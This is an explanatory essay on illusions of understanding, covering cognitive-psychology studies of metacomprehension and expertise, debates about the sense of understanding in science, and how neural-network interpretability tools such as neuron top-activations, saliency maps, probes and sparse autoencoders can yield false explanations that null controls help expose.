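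People who feel doubt when they make one kind of mistake may not feel it when they make another. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) compared three kinds of probability problem and found that fewer people detected the conflict as the problems became more complex. It found little evidence that the same people detected it each time. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* similarly argues that having a correct intuition depends on the person and the problem.

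All of these puzzles also have answers that people already know or could work out. De Neys's explanation is that people have a faint correct intuition that competes with the tempting answer. Someone with a wrong mental model of a zipper may have no such intuition.

### When feeling no confusion is good evidence

Suppose someone moves to a new town and forms a mental map of its streets. If the map puts the bakery at the next left, they can find out within a minute whether it is there. If they walk between different places for a month and are never surprised, the map is probably right. But if they only walk from home to the station, they have learned only that one route works, and the rest of the map could be badly wrong.

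The walks are good evidence because the map makes definite predictions, the feedback is fast, and the tests vary. Definite predictions and fast feedback make a wrong mental model more likely to cause confusion, which moves the walker from the table's 20% row towards its 90% row. Varied tests are more independent, so five of them can bring the chance of error closer to 5% than to 36%. A doctor who treats a patient once and never hears from them again may be no more confused than the walker, but has much less reason to trust the diagnosis.

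Fast feedback doesn't always correct a misunderstanding. *You're wrong!* reports two studies in which people solved 15 versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle, and half of them learned during the middle third whether each answer was right. On average, this didn't improve their accuracy significantly more than repetition alone. Being told that ten cents is wrong doesn't show someone which words they misread. The few people who did improve had tended to slow down more on the trick problems before they got any feedback.

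Becoming less confident isn't enough either. Ackerman and Thompson describe a study in which training students on difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but didn't make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who comes to doubt everything equally will make fewer confident mistakes, but still can't use the absence of confusion to tell which of their mental models are right.

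## Does expertise protect scientists?

Expertise seems to give scientists only limited protection against illusions of understanding. People who know a subject well can usually tell that they understand it better than other subjects, but there is little evidence that they are better than beginners at telling which parts they understand. But most of the research tested students, so the claim that scientists share these illusions depends heavily on arguments about how scientists work and on examples from the history of science.

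### Judging texts in one's own subject

In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein (1987) report feeling that they could judge how well they had understood a text, although the readers in their experiments usually couldn't. They thought the difference might be that they mostly read about subjects they knew well. To test this, they recruited students who had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory.

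Over two days, the students read 16 one-paragraph texts about physics and 16 about music. For each text, they rated their confidence that they could judge an inference from its main principle, and then judged one as true or false. Within each subject, metacomprehension accuracy, which is 0 when ratings are unrelated to test results, averaged only 0.06 for music and 0.02 for physics. For the physics texts, it was lower among students who had taken more physics. Glenberg and Epstein's equation predicts an accuracy of 0.32 for a student with average music training and no physics courses, and 0.02 for one with the same music training and the average number of physics courses, about two and a half.

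The students did better when they compared texts from different subjects, with an average accuracy of 0.20 across all 32 texts. But they could do this without judging individual texts, since a physics student could expect to do better on physics than on music. To check this, Glenberg and Epstein replaced each student's 32 ratings with two, one for the music texts and one for the physics texts, calculated only from the courses the student had taken. The calculated ratings had an accuracy of 0.22, so knowing only a student's courses was enough to predict their results about as well as the student could.

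Students were also more confident about texts whose topics they found more familiar (a correlation of 0.63). In *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) similarly concluded from three other experiments that readers seemed to rate their familiarity with the general subject instead of what they had learned from the text. A physics student who reads a muddled paragraph about magnetism might feel confident because they already know a lot about magnetism.

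The students were much better at judging their answers after giving them, with accuracies of 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics. Apparently, they couldn't tell how well they would use a principle until they had used it.

### Does the finding hold up?

In *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) report that over 100 publications have cited Glenberg and Epstein's study for the idea that expertise makes people worse at judging their comprehension. They found several problems with the study. Glenberg and Epstein had shown that extra physics courses changed the accuracy of students' judgments differently for physics texts and music texts, but they hadn't tested whether the decline for physics texts was itself distinguishable from zero. Extra music courses had no such effect on music texts. Glenberg and Epstein had also tested comprehension of each text with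 a single true-or-false question, which a student could get right half the time by guessing.

Jee and colleagues ran a modified version with 98 undergraduates. The students read five texts on baseball topics, such as curve balls and corked bats, and five on general topics. After each text, they predicted how many of five short-answer questions they would get right. A separate 45-question quiz measured how much they knew about baseball.

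Students who knew more about baseball did better on the baseball texts and expected to do better. But they were neither reliably better nor worse at telling which of the texts they had understood. The correlation between baseball knowledge and this ability, called metacomprehension accuracy, was −0.08, so knowledge accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in accuracy between students. With 98 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.12, so it remains possible that accuracy declines slightly with knowledge. On average, the students underestimated their scores. They expected to answer 2.5 questions per baseball text correctly and answered 3.1.

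The more knowledgeable students did better on another measure, how close their predictions were to the number of questions they got right (a correlation of 0.25). But this measure can make people look like better judges of their own comprehension just because they know more. Suppose two people both predict three right answers for every text without thinking about it. If one knows the subject and gets three right while the other gets one, the first person's predictions are more accurate only because they did better on the test.

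### Better learners who expected to forget

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* by measuring only how well people could tell the items they would remember from those they would forget. They combined data from 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied words or images, predicted how likely they were to remember each one, and then tried to recall them. People who remembered more were slightly worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. The correlation was −0.10, so how much people remembered accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this ability.

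Hu and colleagues tested three explanations. A simulation suggested that the result wasn't a statistical accident of using the same test to measure both memory and accuracy. Good learners also spread their ratings about as widely as other people, so they weren't just rating everything highly. The result seemed to arise because they remembered many of the items they had expected to forget. If two people each expect to forget ten words, and one forgets nine while the other forgets four, the second person has the better memory but made the worse predictions.

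In another experiment, Hu and colleagues measured 102 students' learning with a task on remembering details of paintings, and their accuracy with a task on learning Swahili words. The better learners were again less accurate, with a correlation of −0.23. An experiment with 481 adults gave a similar result.

These people underestimated themselves, which is the opposite of an illusion of understanding, and remembering a list of words is very different from understanding a scientific theory. But the result is evidence against the idea that people who are good at learning something must also be good at judging how well they have learned it.

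### Explaining one's own field

The best evidence that experts have this illusion comes from asking them to explain things. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that people with more expertise were more confident that they could explain topics in their field, but were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they tried. People with more education judged their understanding accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overrated it on topics related to what they had studied in depth.

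Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people fail to realise how much detail they have forgotten. A chemistry graduate may remember once being able to explain how a catalyst works and assume they still can. This might not apply to a researcher who works with catalysts every day, but researchers forget too. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that a scientist can end up remembering little more than the conclusion of their own published study. Notes might make this worse, since a short summary can bring back the feeling of having understood the study without bringing back the reasoning.

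Other experts could correct such mistakes, but peer review catches only some of them. In the BMJ's test with planted errors, reviewers reported fewer than a third of the major ones.

### Is the feeling of understanding any use to science?

J. D. Trout's *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) argues that scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding, because good explanations don't always produce it and bad ones sometimes do. Astronomers who believed that the Sun and planets circled the Earth could account for the planets' movements in detail, and presumably felt that they understood them. The feeling still influences which explanations scientists accept.

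Trout blamed hindsight bias as well as general overconfidence. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think they could have predicted something once they know it has happened. An explanation given after an experiment may feel obvious partly because everyone already knows the result. The criticisms of research on general overconfidence don't remove this second reason for doubt.

The philosopher Henk de Regt replied in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004) that Trout had confused the feeling of understanding with the skill of using a theory. De Regt and Dennis Dieks consider a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Scientists need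 this skill to build explanations, since they have to decide how a theory applies to each case.

This is a better defence of understanding than of the feeling of understanding. A scientist can also be skilled at using a theory and still be wrong about the world. Ylikoski warns that people who have worked hard to master a theory may mistake their grasp of the theory for a grasp of what it describes. An economist could immediately say what a set of equations implies about a recession, even if the equations describe real recessions badly.

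Stephen Grimm defended the feeling more directly in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009). In his view, its reliability depends on a person's other beliefs. If an explanation feels right because it fits those beliefs, the feeling should be a fairly good guide when they are accurate. A mechanic who knows engines well can reasonably trust the feeling that a worn belt explains a noise. But for the trainee teachers who watched the video about stored force, the wrong explanation fitted what they already believed about moving objects. Scientists working on a new problem often can't tell whether the feeling is reliable, because their background beliefs may also be wrong.

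C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), is more worried about what the feeling makes people do. Like Keil, he thinks people treat a sense of clarity as a sign that they have investigated enough, so someone can stop others from asking questions by making a bad idea feel clear. His examples are conspiracy theories, which make it easy to explain almost anything, and the simple numerical measures that institutions use to judge success. A committee that ranks researchers by citation counts may feel that it has settled who does the best work, even though the counts only show how often other people cite each researcher's papers.

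Even when nobody is manipulating a scientist, a tidy explanation can feel clear to them just because it leaves out the difficult parts. That feeling could still help the scientist choose which idea to work on next, as long as they test the idea afterwards.

### Why scientists might share the illusion

Ylikoski argued in 2009 that scientists probably overestimate their understanding. They have the same kind of minds as everyone else, and their training does little to help them judge explanations. Journals give authors detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often appear in vague form in the discussion section. Someone who has tried to explain a zipper can also read a correct explanation and see what they missed, but a researcher working on an unsolved problem has no correct explanation to compare theirs with.

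Scientists also have to rely on people in other fields. They can't test most of what those people know, so they go by signs such as reputation. Scientists also have good reasons to make their own understanding sound impressive. A whole research community can overestimate what it understands because each member assumes that somebody else has worked out the details. When researchers choose a theory to work on, they also have to guess what it might explain in the future, which is even harder to judge than what it explains now.

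Some of the causes Ylikoski suggests could prevent confusion. People usually look for an explanation when something surprises them, and may then discover how little they know. Familiar things that behave as expected don't force them to look. When scientists find a category for something strange, it stops bothering them, and they may mistake their relief for understanding. They may also overestimate how much a hypothesis explains because they are so sure it is true.

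Ylikoski calls these suggestions "a bit speculative" and says he found little relevant research on scientists. He also allows that some of the causes could make people underestimate their understanding. His argument gives good reasons to expect the illusion in science, but it can't show how common the illusion is.

### When accurate predictions mislead

Shiffrin and colleagues claim that scientists in every field usually believe they understand more than they do, and that accurate prediction makes the problem worse. If an equation predicts the data well, scientists may assume it also describes the cause and stop looking for a better explanation.

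Newton's dice problem is one example. In 1693 the diarist Samuel Pepys asked him which of three results was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. Newton correctly calculated that the first was the most likely. The chances are 66.5%, 61.9% and 59.7%.

To explain why, Newton imagined the dice in groups of six. He said the first player needs a six from only one group, while the others need one from every group. But a single group can contain two sixes, so the second player can win even if the other group has none. Newton's explanation doesn't depend on how many sides the dice have, so it would give the same answer for four-sided dice, with fours in place of sixes. That answer would be wrong, because the chances become 82%, 84% and 86%, which makes the first player the least likely to win. Newton's faulty reasoning happened to give the right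 answer to Pepys's question.

Shiffrin and colleagues also give an example of a plausible explanation that leads to a wrong prediction. Launching nuclear waste into the Sun is harder than sending it out of the solar system, although the Sun's enormous gravity might make it seem easy. Anything launched from Earth already shares Earth's speed of about 30 kilometres a second around the Sun. It needs only about 12 more to escape the solar system, but would have to lose almost all 30 to fall into the Sun.

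Their main example in the first part of the essay is linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data, which they think is harder to understand than scientists realise. It can give misleading results when researchers combine different groups. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95). This is possible because 85% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where both groups had fewer children, and 94% of English-speaking families lived elsewhere. Someone who saw only the national averages could easily invent a convincing reason why French speakers had smaller families.

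The statistician Frederic Lord published a harder example, a puzzle, in 1967. A school weighs its students at the start and end of the year. Individual students gain or lose weight, but the boys' average and the girls' average both stay the same. One statistician concludes that the year had no effect on either group. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys gained more.

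The second result arises because, when a boy and a girl weigh the same, he tends to be light for a boy and she tends to be heavy for a girl. Each is likely to end the year closer to the average for their own sex. Respected experts have defended the second statistician for decades, but Shiffrin and colleagues side with the first, as Lord did. They take the disagreement as a sign of how hard even a simple method is to understand.

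### Do the examples show an illusion?

Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, reply that both of Lord's statisticians are right because they answer different questions. One asks how much each group changed, and the other asks how boys and girls with the same starting weight compare. Kellen and Spektor say the regression is easy enough to understand, but people expect it to answer a question they haven't stated precisely.

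This makes Lord's puzzle a poor example of scientists failing to understand regression. But a statistician who argued for years that the other side was wrong, without realising that the two sides were asking different questions, would still have overestimated their own understanding of the problem.

Kellen and Spektor object more broadly that the essay's message is too general to be useful, and that the essay never separates having an illusion from being wrong. They see Newton's mistake as one faulty explanation of one puzzle, and perhaps a normal first step, since mathematicians often propose a rough argument and repair it when someone finds a counterexample. They also doubt that ChatGPT belongs in the same discussion, because it isn't clear what ChatGPT is supposed to be a theory of.

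Whether an error is also an illusion of understanding depends on how much the person feels they understand. Newton's explanation was wrong, but we can't tell from the calculation how sure he was of it. He had an illusion if he would have bet on the explanation for four-sided dice, but not if he thought of it as a rough guess.

Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, agree that scientists' understanding is limited, but object that the essay is vague enough to create illusions of its own. They say it leaves unclear whether scientists are wrong about the true explanation or about how uncertain they should be. A scientist could have the wrong explanation but be as unsure of it as they should be.

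One of the examples in Shiffrin and colleagues' essay supports their complaint, though they don't mention it. To illustrate chaos, they tell readers to take a fraction *x*, replace it with 3 × (1 − *x*), and keep repeating. They say nobody can predict the result many steps ahead, but a short formula gives it exactly for any number of steps, because each step triples the distance from 0.75 and switches to the other side of it. They may have meant 3*x*(1 − *x*), a rule from a family that mathematicians often use to illustrate chaos. That version isn't chaotic either, because the results settle slowly towards two thirds.

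Haaf and colleagues also reject the claim that scientists relax once their equations fit the data. Psychologists have argued for decades about small mismatches between equations and data on how people speed up with practice. Haaf and colleagues say that, if anything, people who build such equations may worry about mismatches too much. This reply is fair for fields where researchers compare precise predictions with data, but it doesn't apply to a case like Pepys's, where the prediction fits perfectly and the explanation is wrong.

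They add that scientists' backgrounds, as well as their minds, limit them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. People usually assume that everyone sees it, but a study that found a sizeable effect in Americans found none in San foragers. Researchers who had tested only people like themselves would have had no reason to doubt that the illusion was universal.

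### How much understanding is enough?

In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) argue that Shiffrin and colleagues hold scientists to an impossible standard. If understanding something meant knowing all its causes, nobody could understand anything. Motz and colleagues suggest asking whether a person understands something well enough for a given purpose. For example, a statistician doesn't need to know everything about regression, only what it can tell them in a particular case under particular assumptions.

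The essay uses the example of monarch butterflies, which take four generations to complete a migration of thousands of miles. One scientist might study why the trip takes several lifetimes, and another might study the molecules involved in navigation. Shiffrin and colleagues see these as incomplete accounts that scientists don't know how to combine, while Motz and colleagues think they answer different questions and can exist side by side. Kellen and Spektor make the related point that knowing more about the molecules doesn't automatically give a deeper understanding of how the whole animal finds its way.

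This is a more reasonable standard, but people can wrongly believe they meet it. Newton correctly told Pepys which bet to take, but his reasoning would not have worked for slightly different dice. Someone who uses an explanation for a new purpose may not realise that it no longer works. Aircraft makers deal with this by testing new designs in wind tunnels, even though they have equations for how air flows over a wing.

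Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, would also use the word "illusion" more sparingly. All scientific explanations are incomplete and may turn out to be wrong, and scientists who accept this aren't deceived. He would keep the word for cases such as when scientists ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how narrowly it applies. In his view, scientists should treat every explanation as provisional and try to prove it wrong.

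Treating everything as provisional could make scientists less overconfident, but it doesn't tell them which explanation to doubt. A physicist can sincerely agree that any theory might be wrong and still not doubt the faulty one they are using. Heck's advice therefore depends mostly on its second part, trying to prove explanations wrong.

Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, think Shiffrin and colleagues don't go far enough. They argue that people have no theories in their heads, not even shallow ones, and improvise answers to fit each situation, which is why their ideas about a subject so often contradict one another. In their view, understanding something better than someone else means doing better under questioning and in unfamiliar cases, including in a laboratory or a clinic.

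Scientists can use the test without accepting this theory of the mind. The test is close to Ylikoski's view that understanding is an ability, and it would have caught Newton's mistake with one question about four-sided dice. The replies differ on what counts as an illusion, but none defends a scientist's feeling of understanding as proof that an explanation is right.

### Will AI tools make the illusion worse?

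The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described four roles that researchers hoped AI would play: searching and summarising the literature, standing in for human participants or other sources of data, analysing large datasets, and judging papers and grant applications. All four appeal to scientists partly because AI seems to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity.

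Messeri and Crockett expected this trust to cause three kinds of illusion. Scientists might think they understand something because an AI tool can predict or explain it, which is a version of the illusion of explanatory depth. They might think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. And they might think AI has no point of view, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who made it. If whole fields came to depend on the same tools, fewer scientists would use other methods that could reveal a mistake.

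A psychologist who replaces survey participants with a language model can run many studies in the time one used to take. But they can study only what people might say in text, and over time they may stop thinking of questions they can't study this way.

Messeri and Crockett based their warning on earlier research, not on an experiment with scientists. Aslanov and Felmer's experiment with a chatbot offers some support. Students who used the chatbot overestimated how good their explanations would be more than students who read the same texts did, but the experiment was small and didn't involve researchers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while research using AI covered a narrower range of topics.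 This fits the worry about exploring too little, but it doesn't show that the scientists understood less or believed they were exploring more than they were.

In their 2026 essay, Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that people trust algorithms partly because experts use them successfully. Myers and Chater seem less concerned in their reply. Scientists have long relied on mathematics and computer simulations to work out consequences that nobody could follow in their head, so using tools they don't fully understand is nothing new.

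Haaf and colleagues describe five levels of understanding a piece of software, from using it as a black box to being able to write it from scratch. They argue that researchers rarely need the highest level, but do need to know what the software assumes, what its limits are, and when its use is appropriate. This is a reasonable demand for a statistical program whose developers have written down its assumptions. It is harder to meet with a language model, because even developers who know exactly how it was trained don't know how it produces its answers.

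## Why do tools for explaining neural networks give false explanations?

Tools for explaining neural networks can give false explanations because they tend to return a clear pattern whether or not the network uses it. Several popular tools have given plausible results even for untrained networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher who sees a clear pattern may feel they understand the network. If they haven't said what would count against their explanation, they may never have a reason to feel confused.

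### Naming a neuron after its strongest inputs

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the inputs that activate it most:

1. Run the network on a large collection of sentences or images.
2. Record the neuron's activation for each one.
3. Pick out the ten or so with the highest activation.
4. Look for something they share, and name the neuron after it.

If the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are all about cooking, a researcher might conclude that the neuron detects cooking. The method is quick, and it had worked well on networks that process images. But the researcher sees only the ten strongest cases from a single collection, which may contain more than a hundred thousand sentences.

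In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a 2018 language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Of 164,246 sentences from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps questions with that wording.

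The researchers then ran the same network on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. This time the top sentences for neuron 221 began with dates and described events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. The top sentences from each collection shared a clear pattern, but the three patterns had nothing obvious in common.

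If neuron 221 detects song titles and the dates were only the closest match in Wikipedia, the dates should have activated it much less strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations between pairs of collections, across all the neurons, and found that they overlapped 38% of the time. So unrelated sentences often activated the same neuron about equally strongly, though the closest-match explanation could still be right for some neurons.

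### Clear patterns in random directions

To find out how common the problem was, the researchers asked annotators to look at sets of ten sentences and note any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic or a sentence structure. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron. Others were the top ten for a "random direction", an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers, such as 0.3 times the first minus 0.8 times the second, and so on. The rest were picked at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

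| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators could imagine patterns, since at least one of them saw something in about half of the random sets. But they agreed on a pattern far more often in the top tens, so imagination explains only a small part of the result. The random directions are a bigger problem for the method. Their top sentences had a clear pattern as often as the neurons' top sentences did, although there is no reason to expect BERT to use an arbitrary mixture of its numbers for anything in particular. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful to study than a random mixture.

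### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion with geometry. The 768 numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions and a neuron is a direction in it. The neuron's top sentences are the points farthest along that direction. Each collection has its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy from the coordinates alone. The top Quora questions are therefore far from the top Wikipedia sentences. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the top ten at the edge of a region tend to be alike.

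The same thing happens on a map. The northernmost villages in Italy are in South Tyrol, where most people speak German, and the northernmost villages in Britain are in the Shetland Islands. Someone who saw only the Italian villages might conclude that "north" means German-speaking, and someone who saw only the British ones might think it means living on an island. Both patterns are real, but they come from the choice of country, not from the meaning of "north."

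A few unusual sentences also came up repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

The researchers did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, it happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words. Most of these trends didn't hold up in the other collections, and only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track certain words, mostly very common ones such as "can" and "is".

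A researcher who reads only the Quora questions is like Wason's participants, who tested only sequences that fitted their guess. "Neuron 221 detects song titles" does make a definite prediction, that song titles will activate the neuron more than other sentences do in any dataset. But the contrary evidence is in Wikipedia, where the researcher doesn't look, so the second of the four steps that lead to confusion doesn't happen.

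BERT is now an old network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, cites the finding as one reason interpretability researchers turned away from individual neurons. But the tools they used instead had problems too.

### Plausible results from random networks

A simple way to test a tool for explaining what a network has learned is to use it on a network that has learned nothing. Several tools have done badly on this test.

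A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after someone replaces the network's weights with random ones. If a network labels a photo "bird", a map that mostly traces the outlines in the photo will highlight the bird whatever the weights are. Viewers can already see where the bird is, so the map matches what they expect, and they can easily assume that the network recognised the bird without noticing anything wrong.

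A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network has learned to recognise positive reviews. *The Dead Salmons* tested this inference with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

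A probe can detect sentiment even in a random network. The network still gives the word "awful" its own fixed list of numbers, and the probe itself can learn to link those numbers with bad reviews. The result doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, where a larger test might have found a significant difference.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, the method that failed on neuron 221. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights. Perhaps the patterns were already in the text, and the random layers largely preserved them. Some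 features of trained networks clearly come from training, but researchers often can't tell which ones from the usual summary scores.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with attention maps, which show how much a language model draws on each word when it processes another. People often take these maps to show relationships between words, such as that between "Labradoodle" and "dog". But the maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the numbers representing the words.

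Their second experiment is less convincing. They trained a program to predict properties of things, such as what category an animal belongs to, from BERT's numbers for each word. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But they didn't change any other properties, so we would expect a small fall if categories make up a small part of the list of properties. When they shuffled all the properties, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, although they write that the program did nearly as well. The program therefore seems to have found some real information about meaning, though part of its score came from the structure of the list.

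Researchers could have tested each of these tools against a definite prediction. For example, if a saliency map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should ruin the map. A researcher who never makes that prediction can look at any number of convincing maps without being surprised, because she has no expectation for them to contradict.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the photographs. The scan divided the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives. The researchers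 deliberately left out the standard correction for running many tests, to show why it matters.

The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem in several forms, and separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

1. Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices, such as the dataset, or comes from running many tests without correcting for it, as with the salmon.
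2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly, like a straight line through data that follow a curve.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
4. A mismatch between the measurement and the claim: for example, a probe shows that someone could work out a review's sentiment from the activations, and the researcher claims that the network works it out.

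The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and gives a small example. A network's input is either 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Which neuron produces the output?

Researchers often test an explanation of a neural network by switching off everything it leaves out and checking whether the output stays the same. If two parts of the network, A and B, can each carry the signal alone, then "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all pass this test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

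A different test can separate them. If the researcher sets the input to 0 but forces one of the neurons to 1, the three explanations predict different outputs:

| Explanation | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| What the network really does | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that both matter predicts both outputs correctly. In a large network, though, a backup route may work only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which neurons to force. Even in very small networks, researchers have found many explanations that fit equally well and contradict one another.

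Backup routes also make it easy to explain away a failed prediction. Suppose a researcher believes that A produces the output, switches A off, and sees no change. They can say that B took over. In this network they would be right, and other researchers have seen parts of real language models compensate in this way. But the first researcher could say the same thing if A had never mattered. Unless they then test B, they will have explained away the mismatch at the fourth step.

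The paper may overstate how many failures come from non-identifiability. Its experiments with probes mostly show a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, which a better comparison largely fixes.

### How a null control works

That comparison is a null control, a run of the method on something known to lack the mechanism the researcher is looking for. *The Dead Salmons* turns it into a statistical test. The researcher scores the explanation on the trained network, then applies the same method to many networks with the same structure but random weights. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). If none of 100 random networks scores that high, the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, it is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. As few as 20 random networks can be enough to get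 below that threshold.

Some findings survive a null control. When the researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers still beat the random copies, though by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations a small language model produced for their names. This time the researchers kept the trained network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each word or part of a word, and randomised only the layers that process them.

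Before any layer had processed them, the embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers lowered it to about 38%. A researcher who compared the trained layers only with guessing would therefore have credited them with information that was already in the embeddings.

The choice of control matters because randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether training the later layers did. Neither control would necessarily have exposed the mistake about neuron 221. Comparing BERT's neurons with random directions showed that they were no easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures, but showing that neuron 221 didn't simply detect song titles required a second collection of text.

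Passing a null control is also only a minimal requirement, as the paper acknowledges. In the example with two neurons, the explanations "only A matters" and "only B matters" could both do far better on the real network than on random ones and still be wrong.

### Are neurons cleaner than they looked?

In 2023, many interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Superposition was the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to separate the concepts.

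Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a language model's computations as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features from a sparse autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

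Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

His essay also reinterprets some of the evidence for superposition, including a finding of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car detector seemed to feed into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that they had misread an ordinary step in the computation. His new interpretation could also be wrong, but if it is right, people kept an influential mental model for years partly because nobody had checked one of its predictions.

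### Would the new tests have caught the old illusion?

Cammarata argues that many neurons with apparently unrelated jobs acquired them through a series of sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He supports this idea by following neurons through training, and it may well be true. But this idea also makes a mismatch easier to explain away, since a determined reader could probably invent a path from song titles to historical dates. Annotators who didn't know whether they were looking at a real neuron or a random direction, as in the BERT experiment, would be a good check on this.

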